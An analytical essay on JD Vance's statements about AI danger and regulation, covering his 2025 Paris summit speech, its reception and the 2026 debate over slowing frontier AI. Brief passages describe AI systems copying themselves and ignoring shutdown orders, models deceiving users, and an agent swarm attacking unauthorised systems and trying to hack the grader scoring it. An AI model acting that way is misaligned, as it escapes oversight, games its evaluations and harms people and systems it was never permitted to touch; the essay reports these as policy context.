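# JD Vance on the dangers of AI and on regulating it

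## Who JD Vance is and what the dispute over AI safety is about

JD Vance became vice president of the United States in January 2025 and has often spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) since then. He has told foreign governments that regulation could cripple the technology, and he has questioned the motives of AI companies that ask for rules. He has also warned of AI-run cyberattacks, surveillance and chatbots that harm young people. He has said he read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may escape human control.

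Vance grew up in Middletown, Ohio, a town that was losing its factories, in a family that struggled with poverty and his mother's drug addiction. According to *JD Vance*, a short biography from the University of Virginia's Miller Center, he joined the Marines after high school, served in Iraq as a military journalist, and then went to Ohio State University and Yale Law School. He practised law briefly, then joined a venture capital firm that the technology investor Peter Thiel had co-founded. His 2016 memoir, *Hillbilly Elegy*, became a best seller, partly because it seemed to explain Donald Trump's appeal to rural white voters. Vance became a Catholic in 2019. Nicholas Welch, an editor at the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes that he had moved from Protestantism to atheism and, for a time, libertarianism before turning to Saint Augustine. Vance had called himself a "Never Trumper", but he sought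 and got Trump's endorsement for the Senate, represented Ohio there from January 2023, and joined Trump's presidential ticket in July 2024.

He is also a likely candidate for president in 2028, though he has not declared. *JD Vance has hidden advantage over Marco Rubio in 2028 race* (Stevenson, 2026) reported on 5 December a poll in which 27 percent of Republican primary voters named Vance as their first choice and 28 percent named Secretary of State Marco Rubio, a gap well inside the margin of error. More voters said they would seriously consider Vance (65 percent) than Rubio (55 percent). So when Vance talks about AI, he is addressing voters he may soon need for himself as well as the audience he speaks to on Trump's behalf.

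### What a vice president can do about AI

The Constitution gives the vice president only two specific roles, according to the legal scholar Joel Goldstein in *The Vice Presidency and Office of the Vice President* (2024). The vice president presides over the Senate, voting only when it is evenly split, and is first in line if the president dies, resigns or cannot serve. A tie-breaking vote could in principle decide an AI bill, but this power is small, and Joe Biden never used it in eight years as vice president.

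The vice president's other powers come from the president. The Justice Department's *Participation of the Vice President in the Affairs of the Executive Branch* (1961), a legal opinion for Vice President Lyndon Johnson, found that the Constitution "neither grants nor forbids" the vice president a part in running the executive branch. The president may delegate almost any task, except those that call for his own judgment, such as deciding whether to sign a bill. One of the opinion's examples is Henry Wallace. In 1941 Franklin Roosevelt made him chairman of a board on wartime economic policy, and government departments had to follow its decisions in that field. Wallace's staff then fought the State Department and other agencies over policy, and in 1943 Roosevelt removed him and abolished the board.

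Vance therefore cannot issue an executive order, which takes the president's signature, or a regulation, which must come from an agency authorized by Congress. He can advise Trump, represent him abroad, convene meetings and speak for the administration. His predecessor, Kamala Harris, did some of this on AI. In May 2023 she was among the officials due to meet the heads of large technology companies, whom the White House had called in to discuss the technology's dangers, according to *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (2023), an Agence France-Presse story on Space War. Vance spoke for the administration on 29 September 2026, when it presented an executive order and an agreement with AI companies. He praised the administration's preference for working with those companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry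 accord* (Robles, 2026).

This arrangement limits how much anyone can read into Vance's words, because vice presidents defend policies they dislike. Dan Quayle, George H. W. Bush's vice president, publicly argued for the 1990 budget's tax rise, which he had opposed, as Goldstein notes. Most recent vice presidents have voiced their disagreements only in private sessions with the president, who can stop listening to them even though he cannot fire them. John Nance Garner, Franklin Roosevelt's first vice president, turned against the New Deal and kept his seat at cabinet meetings, but after 1938 he was "little more than an observer", according to the Justice Department opinion.

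A speech by Vance is good evidence of what the administration wants people to hear, but weaker evidence of his own opinion. His silence on a decision is hardly evidence of his opinion, since he may have argued against it in private. To learn what the government will do about AI, one has to look at orders, rules, contracts and budgets.

### What the two sides disagree about

AI safety is the work and rules intended to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or acting against their makers' intentions. For example, before releasing a new model, a developer might have biologists check whether it will help a beginner make a dangerous virus.

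The harm people disagree about most is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. For example, a system might copy itself onto computers its developer cannot reach and keep running after the developer orders it to shut down. The best-known fictional version is Skynet, the military network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Vance has dismissed the Skynet fear. In the same remarks, he warned that powerful frontier models already pose significant cybersecurity risks, according to the Indian news agency IANS in *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026).

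A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. One example is Mythos, which the AI company Anthropic gave only a limited release in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit software flaws by itself. A frontier model may be ordinary a year later, so a rule that covers "frontier models" needs some measure of which models qualify.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks, such as a system that could outdo the best scientists in every field. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has also used "super intelligence", or "SI", as its name for AI in general, so an official statement about SI may refer only to existing chatbots.

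Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. If Congress barred states from regulating AI, for example, California could no longer enforce its 2025 law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Preemption matters more for AI than for most industries because Congress had passed no general AI law when Vance took office, and the states had begun to write their own. Preempting state laws without replacing them with a federal one would leave developers with few AI-specific duties.

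People who want such rules argue that competition gives developers reason to release models before they understand what the models can do, and that the public bears risks it never agreed to. They ask for mandatory testing, reports to the government, and in some cases a power to stop a release. Their opponents reply that nobody knows enough yet to write good rules, that paperwork burdens small firms most, and that a country that slows its own developers may let China take the lead.

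Much of the dispute is about how likely the worst harms are and how soon they could come. People also disagree about whether the government could reduce those harms without unacceptable drawbacks. Someone who is frightened of AI may still expect a regulator to make matters worse. Rules to protect children from chatbots can also appeal to people who think the talk of catastrophe is overblown.

### The policy Vance's administration inherited

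President Biden's government began by persuading AI companies to make voluntary promises. Two months after the White House meeting of May 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised to have their systems tested before release by people inside and outside the companies.

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI. It drew on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president make demands of industry for national security. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department and share the results of its safety tests. No publicly known model had reached that threshold at the time. The order also told federal agencies to write testing guidance and study risks in their own fields. It did not require a licence, and it gave no official the power to block a model because of its test results.

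That made it much lighter than the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in August 2024 and puts legal duties on developers in proportion to risk. Presidents can revoke executive orders, and Trump revoked Biden's on 20 January 2025, the day he and Vance took office. Other Biden AI policies were not revoked with it. Biden's Commerce Department had set up a US AI Safety Institute, which had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. The department had also restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

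Governments had meanwhile begun to meet about AI safety. The first summit opened at Bletchley Park in England two days after Biden signed his order. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a nonbinding declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and that countries should work together to understand the danger. The practical results were a scientific report on AI risks, which the signatories commissioned from an international panel, and the safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced around the time of the meeting.

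At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the Chinese firm Zhipu AI, promised to publish how they would measure severe risks and at what level a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below that level. Each company would set its own thresholds, and the agreement had no means of enforcement. Ten countries and the European Union also agreed to link their safety institutes in a network.

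The emphasis had shifted by the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The French called it the AI Action Summit, where the British had called theirs the AI Safety Summit, and used it to announce investments. Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, that more than 60 countries, including China, signed a pledge to make AI "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure, and trustworthy".

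The United States did not sign. In his first major policy speech as vice president, given at the summit, Vance warned against overregulation. Britain did not sign either, but for nearly the opposite reason. A spokesman for its prime minister said the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the meeting a "missed opportunity" to address the technology's urgent challenges. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the NATO commander in charge of modernising the alliance, still warned in Paris that without some means of controlling AI, people would one day "lose control of everything".

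### The question about Vance

In July 2024, days after Trump chose Vance as his running mate, Scott Nover's *Vance offers AI contradictions* described a conflict in Vance's views. Vance wanted less regulation of AI and said that technology companies talked up existential risks as a lobbying tactic. Yet he also praised Lina Khan, the Biden appointee who was suing those companies for abusing their market power and who supported AI regulation. Asked to sum Vance up, Jon Lieber of the Eurasia Group, a firm that analyses political risk, replied, "What do you get when you cross a tech bro with a luddite?" Lieber expected a politician who put working families first to be fairly hostile to policies that sped up disruptive technology, but he expected this hostility to produce only a limited number of policies that restrained the technology.

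Vance's position on AI has become more puzzling over his two years in office. He does not oppose every rule, and in September 2026 he called on Congress and the White House to agree on rules that address AI's risks while keeping the United States ahead of China, according to IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026). But in the same remarks he cast doubt on the companies asking for regulation, and by then his warnings about AI had become darker than any he gave as a senator.

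*Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (Lotz, 2026), published on 2 September, attributes the quoted phrase to Vance. Twelve days later, in a clip that the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) transcribed, Vance said that "just personally" he felt a little weird about frontier AI companies begging the government to regulate them, and that it looked to him like "a bit of a trojan horse". How do his warnings about AI fit with his opposition to regulating it?

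## The Paris speech of February 2025

Vance spoke at the Grand Palais on the morning of 11 February 2025, after the summit's two hosts, President Emmanuel Macron of France and Prime Minister Narendra Modi of India. David Sanger (2025), in *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of February 11, 2025*, told the rest of the press corps that Vance had warned the Europeans in particular that the United States planned to dominate AI, and had spent no time on "guardrails" against abuse of the technology. The make-up of the American delegation had already suggested that safety would get little attention. Four days before the speech, Reuters' *Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff* (2025) had reported, citing three unnamed sources, that no technical staff from the US AI Safety Institute would travel with Vance.

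Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes. Near the start he said, "I'm not here, this morning, to talk about AI safety," according to the full transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He had come to talk about "AI opportunity". He said that people who meet to discuss a new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite.

### Four points and the reasons for them

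Vance's first point was that American AI would remain the "gold standard" and that the United States would be other countries' "partner of choice". He said the country already had every layer of the industry, from chip design to algorithms to applications, and would keep its lead by having the most powerful systems built at home with American-designed and American-made chips. He listed chip design among the country's strengths, but not chip manufacturing. Taiwan made most of the world's most advanced chips. He credited the American lead to "an open regulatory environment" that encouraged companies to experiment and invest. He said that more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world might spend on AI in 2028 would probably go to the United States. That figure does not show that light regulation was the cause, because the United States also had the largest capital markets and cloud-computing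 companies, and much of the money might have come under somewhat stricter rules.

Vance spent the most time on his second point, that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He said heavy rules would stop the work of startups and graduate students, and would deter innovators from taking the risks that a new industrial revolution needs. They would also favour the large companies that, in his view, often ask for them. He cited two European laws as evidence. The Digital Services Act makes online platforms police what their users post, including what he called "so-called misinformation". He said the General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law, costs small firms so much in legal work that some block users in the European Union.

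Neither law deals with what a frontier model might do. The EU's AI Act does, but Vance never named it. His examples show that an ill-suited rule can burden small firms, which few supporters of AI regulation would deny. They are much less relevant to a rule requiring safety tests from the few companies that can afford to train a frontier model. His objection to "excessive" regulation also leaves open how much he would accept.

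The third point was that AI must stay free of "ideological bias" and that no one should turn American AI into a tool of censorship. Vance recalled image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man and American soldiers of the First World War as women. His reason was that people can take in information, form their own ideas and argue with each other, so nobody needs to filter what they see. He then said that "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch their users and censor speech.

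Aaron Mannes, in *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, found this passage muddled. He asked whether, if speech is free, a company may build a chatbot whose answers are based on Marxist philosophy. The objection is a good one, because Vance went beyond promising restraint and said the administration would "ensure" that AI systems developed in America are free of bias. A government can do that only by deciding what counts as bias and acting on it. That would be a rule about the content of AI systems, and Vance had just attacked Europe's content rules.

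In his last point, Vance promised workers that AI would make them more productive and better paid. He said it would "never replace human beings", because most of its immediate uses supplement human work.

### What he meant by safety

In a passage about energy, Vance complained that too many friendly countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids while the AI industry needed a lot of electricity and semiconductors. He then said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building, from power plants to chip factories.

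Vance was therefore setting safety against construction, which is an odd contrast because neither takes staff or materials from the other. A developer can test whether its model helps people make a virus while a contractor builds a gas plant two states away. The two do compete for politicians' attention, and Vance more or less said so half a minute before the end of the speech. He told the audience that his remarks did not mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window, but focus matters", and that the focus now had to be on opportunity.

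He did not say which concerns should stay, but the rest of the speech gives a fair idea, because he used or implied several meanings of "safety" and treated them differently.

Vance rejected the view that developers should hold back until they understand the risks. He said the administration's coming AI action plan would avoid "an overly precautionary regulatory regime". He also rejected most safety rules about content, but he accepted that protecting a child from a predator online was legitimate. He said that keeping an adult from an opinion that a government calls misinformation was "something quite different". He was less absolute about international rules than his tone suggested. He asked for international regulation that fosters AI "rather than strangles it", and he said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

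Vance still addressed security, though he did not call it safety. He said the administration would protect American AI and chips "from theft and misuse", extend those protections with allies, and stop adversaries from getting "AI capabilities that threaten all of our people". He warned other governments against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, such as surveillance cameras and 5G equipment, because it lets those states into a country's information systems. He did not name China, but he clearly meant it.

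In that passage, Vance concedes that AI capabilities could threaten a whole population, so he does not think the technology is harmless. In his account, however, the threat always comes from the people who hold the technology.

Vance's speech does not mention loss of control, even to dismiss it as impossible, unlikely or too far off to matter. The subject was familiar in Paris that week. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley, had just come out, and the French organisers gave it a side event. Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, describes the report as a 298-page synthesis by about 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The risks it covered included AI permanently evading human oversight. The text of the speech does not show why Vance left the subject out. He may have thought the idea fanciful, or real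 but unhelpful to mention in front of Europeans he wanted to talk out of regulating.

### Lafayette's sword

Vance came closest to a general view of AI's dangers in his closing story. The day before, he had held the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. (The location is inaudible in the transcript, but an account from London Business School gives it as Les Invalides, which houses France's army museum.) Weapons like that sabre, he said, are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". If countries held themselves back on "things that could be conceived of as dangerous, things like AI", he said, they would change the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

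The argument is that AI is like a weapon, in that how dangerous it is depends on who holds it, so the way to be safe is to make sure the right people have it. On this view, holding back is a mistake because it leaves AI to the wrong people.

Vance's comparison of AI to a sword works reasonably well for misuse. The same model can help a hospital find holes in its network or help a criminal break in through them, and keeping it from the criminal is a sensible aim. But this is harder with AI than with a sword, because someone who steals a model's files can copy them without limit, and the owner, who still has the originals, may not notice the theft.

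But a sword has no aims and stays where people leave it, so what it does depends mostly on the character of the person holding it. Many safety researchers deny that this will hold for advanced AI. In its statement on the summit, Anthropic said its research had shown "significant evidence" that models can deceive their users and pursue goals in unintended ways, even after training that looked innocuous. If a well-meaning American company trained a system to run other companies' computer networks, and the system picked up a goal that nobody meant to give it, the system would be dangerous even though it was in the right hands.

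If that can happen, the third step fails too. Building a powerful system before China protects people from what China might do with it, but not from the system itself, and hurrying would leave less time to find the fault.

A defender of Vance could fairly describe Anthropic's experiments as showing only that the tools sometimes malfunction, since nobody thinks a car with bad brakes has a will of its own. But the comparison still fails, because people test brakes before they sell the car. The case for testing AI models is that they may do something their makers did not intend and may not be able to stop in time, whether or not the models want anything.

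In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, a furious commentary, the widely read AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took Vance's phrase "could be conceived of as dangerous" to imply that AI is not dangerous at all unless the wrong people get it first. That goes too far, since Vance compared AI to a sabre, but he did come close to saying that the danger depends on who gets it first. Mowshowitz also quotes Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety and shares much of Vance's enthusiasm for building. Miles would like fusion power, gene editing and space travel as soon as possible, because "most technologies fail in survivable ways". He makes an exception for superintelligence, which he fears might not fail in a survivable way. Vance and Miles could therefore agree about power plants and still disagree about whether a first serious failure of AI would leave anyone able to correct it.

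### The declaration the United States did not sign

Deepa Shivaram reports in *Vice President Vance lays out AI vision very different from Biden administration's*, for the American broadcaster NPR, that an anonymous White House official said it would be "inappropriate" for the United States to sign the summit's declaration before Trump's AI action plan was ready. The official's reported explanation covers only the timing, not what, if anything, the administration disliked in the text.

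*France's AI Action Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, said that the Americans had reportedly objected to the summit statement's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a report in *The Times* that the United States had made it a condition that the text not mention existential risk (the risk that AI could end or permanently cripple humanity), AI's environmental impact or the United Nations.

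If *The Times* was right, American negotiators helped keep the gravest risks out of a declaration that their government then declined to sign. The evidence for this is thin. The published declaration still included language on making AI sustainable for the planet, so the Americans evidently did not get everything they reportedly demanded. The French hosts also had their own reasons to avoid discussing catastrophe at an event meant to attract investment.

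The declaration contained very little about AI safety, so the refusal to sign it does not prove that Vance's government had turned against AI safety. According to CSIS, the statement was very short, and its signatories agreed to launch a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest, create a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs, and give more attention to AI's environmental impact. CSIS describes nothing in it that would have required a developer to test a model.

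Some of the people most worried about AI did not want countries to sign the Paris text. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, urged governments not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious. Wildeford was glad that the United States and Britain stayed out. He pointed out that the Bletchley declaration had warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and that the Paris text left out that problem in favour of what he called platitudes. His reasons were close to Britain's stated one, that the text did too little on national security, but not to the American ones.

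Vance's manner probably did more to suggest a rupture with Europe than the US refusal to sign the summit declaration. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke directly after him, and he left without hearing her. Their positions were closer than this suggested. Von der Leyen said that AI "has to be safe", but she also promised to cut red tape, according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*. When they met that afternoon, she praised the optimism in his speech, Sanger noted. Macron had built the summit around investment before Vance arrived, and Vance told his hosts he was pleased by the "deregulatory flavor" of the conversations there.

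### How people received the speech

*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle in favour of "permissionless innovation", which lets people build and sell new technology without first getting permission. It treated his invitation to Europe to change course as the most important part of the speech. It argued that layers of cautious rules had left Europe with few leading technology companies, and that if such rules held back American companies too, autocratic governments would fill the gap and put free speech and privacy at risk around the world.

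China is an awkward example for this argument. R Street itself cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models had just startled the American industry, as a wake-up call. DeepSeek built those models under a government that controlled AI at home more tightly than Washington did. Those controls mostly concern political content, so they don't show that safety tests would burden companies little, but they do make it harder to believe that regulation as such kills an AI industry.

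The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, applied the speech to American domestic policy. Michael Richards (2025), a policy director there, welcomed the turn from safety to opportunity and said that new AI rules should rely primarily on existing laws. He complained that legislators in Colorado, Texas, California and Virginia were proposing what he called EU-style regulation, and asked Congress for a single national strategy. Vance had aimed his speech at the EU and had not mentioned the states.

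The Free Press, an American news and opinion site, liked Vance as much as his argument. Its writer had expected him to read out someone else's words about technology, but found that he plainly understood the subject. The piece called the speech perhaps the best example yet of a "MAGA fusionism" that joins nationalism to optimism about technology. It also contrasted America with Europe, which it said leads in regulation but "lacks an actual AI industry". Europe does, however, have Mistral, a French AI company that Macron promoted throughout the summit.

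Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI partly to be taken more seriously as an independent voice, wrote *Emergency blog post* at the airport on his way home. He was heartened by Vance's promise to guard against theft. Vance had listed "AI" separately from "chip technologies", and Brundage took this to mean that the government would protect the models and the secrets behind them as well as the hardware. He called security "the new safety", a neglected problem on which both parties might agree.

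Brundage also thought Vance might accept safety rules if they were light, aimed only at the most extreme risks, and free of influence from the largest technology companies. He said he was reading between the lines. Vance had played down every other kind of risk but had said that not all safety concerns go out the window, so Brundage inferred that the remaining concerns must be the extreme ones. This reading is generous, because Vance never mentioned the extreme risks that do not involve a foreign adversary, and a listener could as easily conclude that he had forgotten them.

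Wildeford agreed with much of what Vance said, including on export security, ideological bias and the excesses of European regulation. But he objected that optimism about AI does not remove its risks. He wanted governments to test models for dangerous abilities, decide in advance what level of ability would be too high, and have a plan for when a model reached it. Earlier summits had at least pushed companies to make such promises, but he wrote that the Paris summit "didn't even take a single step in this direction".

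Other critics also thought the summit had abandoned its purpose. Mowshowitz called the speech "suicidal" and said that the French and the Americans had got together to dance on the grave of international cooperation on AI safety. He quoted the researcher Stephen Casper, who asked people to imagine a climate summit renamed the "Energy Action Summit", full of fossil fuel companies, with a final agreement that never mentioned the climate. The comparison is a good one for anyone who already accepts that the danger from AI is real, but a reader who doubts it, as many officials in Paris did, will think the summit was right to change the subject.

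Some critics were happy to hear less about catastrophe. In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars John Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift from existential threats towards jobs, rights and sustainability, but objected to Vance's pressure on other countries. They argued that if "America First" is a principle and not just selfishness, it must allow other nations to put their own interests and values first, including in how they regulate speech. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also welcomed the end of the old safety agenda, but he wanted to keep the institutes that test models, "under whatever name", so that companies would continue to deal with foreseeable risks.

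Gregory Allen, who ran AI work at CSIS, criticized the speech by appealing to one of Vance's own concerns, competition with China. He agreed that overregulation was a reasonable worry, but told Shivaram that "throwing out the baby with the bathwater" on safety and security could give China an opening to lead on the subject. China had signed the declaration, and it announced its own counterpart to the safety institutes around the time of the summit.

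By May 2026, the administration was considering government reviews of new models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, a column by a journalist who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, said officials had come to realise that the concerns "were no mere hand-wringing". The model Mythos had changed their minds because they feared what hackers or a hostile state could do with it. Vance's sword comparison covers that danger, but Mythos undercut his dismissal of precaution in the speech, since the government could hardly keep such a model out of the wrong hands if it learned what the model could do only after release.

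## Vance's argument that AI companies want regulation for their own benefit

Vance applied the idea of regulatory capture to AI before he became vice president. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules that govern it, so that they serve existing firms and not the public. The economist George Stigler made the classic argument for the idea in 1971, writing that industries usually seek out regulation and benefit from it most. American trucking companies, for example, spent decades defending federal licences that kept new competitors off their routes.

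### From the Senate to Paris

On 11 July 2024, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate, Vance spoke at a Senate hearing on privacy and AI. He said the heads of large technology companies often come to Congress to talk about "the terrible safety dangers of this new technology" and ask for regulation as quickly as possible. Vance worried that anything Congress did "under duress from the current incumbents" would help those companies and not the American consumer. He said it would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have".

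He favoured open-source AI instead, meaning models whose files anyone can download, run and modify. In a post that March, he had named left-wing bias as one of the biggest risks of AI and open source as the solution. If a few companies own all the good models, they set the prices and decide how the models answer political questions. A user who dislikes an open model's answers can retrain it or switch to someone else's version.

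Vance had also called for the breakup of Google. He thought Lina Khan, Biden's head of the Federal Trade Commission, was "doing a pretty good job" of enforcing antitrust law. Welch saw no conflict between this and Vance's dislike of AI regulation, because he thought Vance saw big technology companies and the Chinese Communist Party as much the same thing. Jon Lieber, the political risk analyst, told Nover that Vance was fundamentally opposed to centralised power. If they are right, Vance could consistently want a weak AI regulator and a strong antitrust agency, because he would expect the regulator to end up protecting large firms and the antitrust agency to break them up.

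In Paris he put the argument more mildly, saying that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. That is good advice about any proposed rule, and the answer could be the public. By September 2026, he seemed much surer that the rules would benefit the incumbent.

### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

On the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that the industry had to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models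 and data. A swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack, and had tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring their work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

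He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety promises. Banks sometimes have supervisors working inside them in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said that some of this would need government support because it was "legally challenging".
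3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify that those governments complied.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. He was not asking anyone to stop training models.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Altman wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and warned against a single person or company using a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) quotes his statement and also describes the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic. Coxon said on social media that he quit because AI companies were gambling with ordinary people's lives, and that AI "could kill us by the end of the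 decade".

Republican leaders replied that safety was the companies' own job. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said on two Sunday television programmes that he opposed a moratorium and that the companies had a responsibility to make their products safe. David Sacks, a technology investor who had designed much of the administration's hands-off approach to AI, had answered Amodei the night before: "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). Sacks also told the companies to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission.

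Reporters asked Vance about this on Monday 14 September, and he gave the "trojan horse" answer. IANS pointed out that he did not name a company or explain what he thought the companies hoped to gain. Asked about the calls for a pause, he said the administration shared the concern about AI but wanted to "regulate smartly", and then brought up the race with China. He also said he didn't think Americans should be scared of anything.

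That week he said more on the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. The Times of Oman's *Don't build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports his remarks at length. Vance asked why people at the frontier of AI were throwing up their hands, saying they had built Frankenstein, and proposing "a one-world governance structure" as the solution. "If you're building Frankenstein, stop," he said, adding that if it was too late for that, they should build defences. He complained that Anthropic's newest models could be used for hacking, and that companies "desperate" for tools to protect themselves could not get access to them.

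The phrase about world governance exaggerates what Amodei had asked for, at least in this essay. He had asked for an attempt to coordinate with China "to the extent this is possible," as governments do in any negotiation.

Vance suggested that the companies had a hidden purpose, but in the same week he conceded that Amodei, who had started the discussion, did not. He said that he did not know Amodei well, though everybody he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest. "It's not cynical. It's not about regulatory capture; he genuinely cares about this."

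### Amodei's proposals in November

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines a law and lists five principles for it. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to tests and audits, and let outside evaluators work inside them. The law would limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, and would set an overall pace for frontier development. The government would be able to block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei again rejected a pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable".

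Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), a post for the conservative magazine National Review, described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026), from the Patriot Post, another conservative outlet, asked who would benefit most from the rules.

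Sacks had criticised a different proposal in August. Amodei, Altman and others had supported an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), a summary of an All-In episode. FINRA is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers fund it and hold some of its board seats, while a federal agency supervises it. The worry about capture is understandable here, because such a body could let the largest AI companies help write the rules for their competitors. It applies less well to a law that Congress writes and a government agency enforces.

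### Does a company's request count against the rule?

Vance has never set his argument out step by step, but it seems to go like this:

1. Large AI companies are asking for regulation.
2. Regulation costs their smaller rivals more than it costs them.
3. So the request is evidence that the rules would serve the companies.
4. So the government should discount it.

Large AI companies have asked for regulation, but they have also worked hard to fight it. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the government should license powerful AI models. A month later Billy Perrigo reported in Time that OpenAI had lobbied the European Union to weaken its AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the most expensive models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government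 to override state AI laws, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that raised over $100 million to oppose candidates who wanted stricter state rules.

Anthropic, by contrast, asked for changes to SB 1047 and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It also endorsed the narrower law that California passed in 2025. Musk supported SB 1047 too. But most incumbents did not act as if safety laws would protect them.

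A defender of Vance could reasonably reply that the companies fight rules that other people write and ask for rules they expect to write themselves. OpenAI's behaviour in 2023 fits this quite well. But if the reply is right, one can infer little from a company's request for "regulation" in general and has to look at the particular rule.

The claim that regulation costs small rivals more is often true, and Vance's example from Paris, the EU's privacy law, is probably the best evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 websites as the law came into force. In the first week, the sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They mostly kept the big suppliers and dropped small ones, so concentration among suppliers rose 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained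 share. The overall effect faded by the end of the year, though it lasted longer in advertising.

That law applied to nearly everyone who handled personal data. Legislators drafting AI safety laws have mostly tried to avoid the problem by exempting small developers. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The main duties in California's 2025 law fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using computing power above a very high threshold. Neither requires anything of a ten-person startup that builds a product on someone else's model.

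*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues that only "deep-pocketed companies such as Anthropic" could afford independent testing. But a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a frontier model can pay to have it tested. The cost might matter to a challenger that has just crossed the threshold for required testing, which is a reason to set that threshold carefully.

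The same piece makes a better point about open-source models. Amodei has told the Senate that these are "going down a very dangerous path", and the Examiner's writer argues that a federal power to block models that fail a safety test would suppress them. Such a power could well affect open models more than closed ones. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if something goes wrong, but nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded, and those people can remove its safeguards. A regulator might therefore reasonably pass a closed model and fail an open one with the same abilities, which would benefit Anthropic because it sells closed models. The danger would still be real and the rule might still be right, but Vance has good reason to check whose interest the rule serves.

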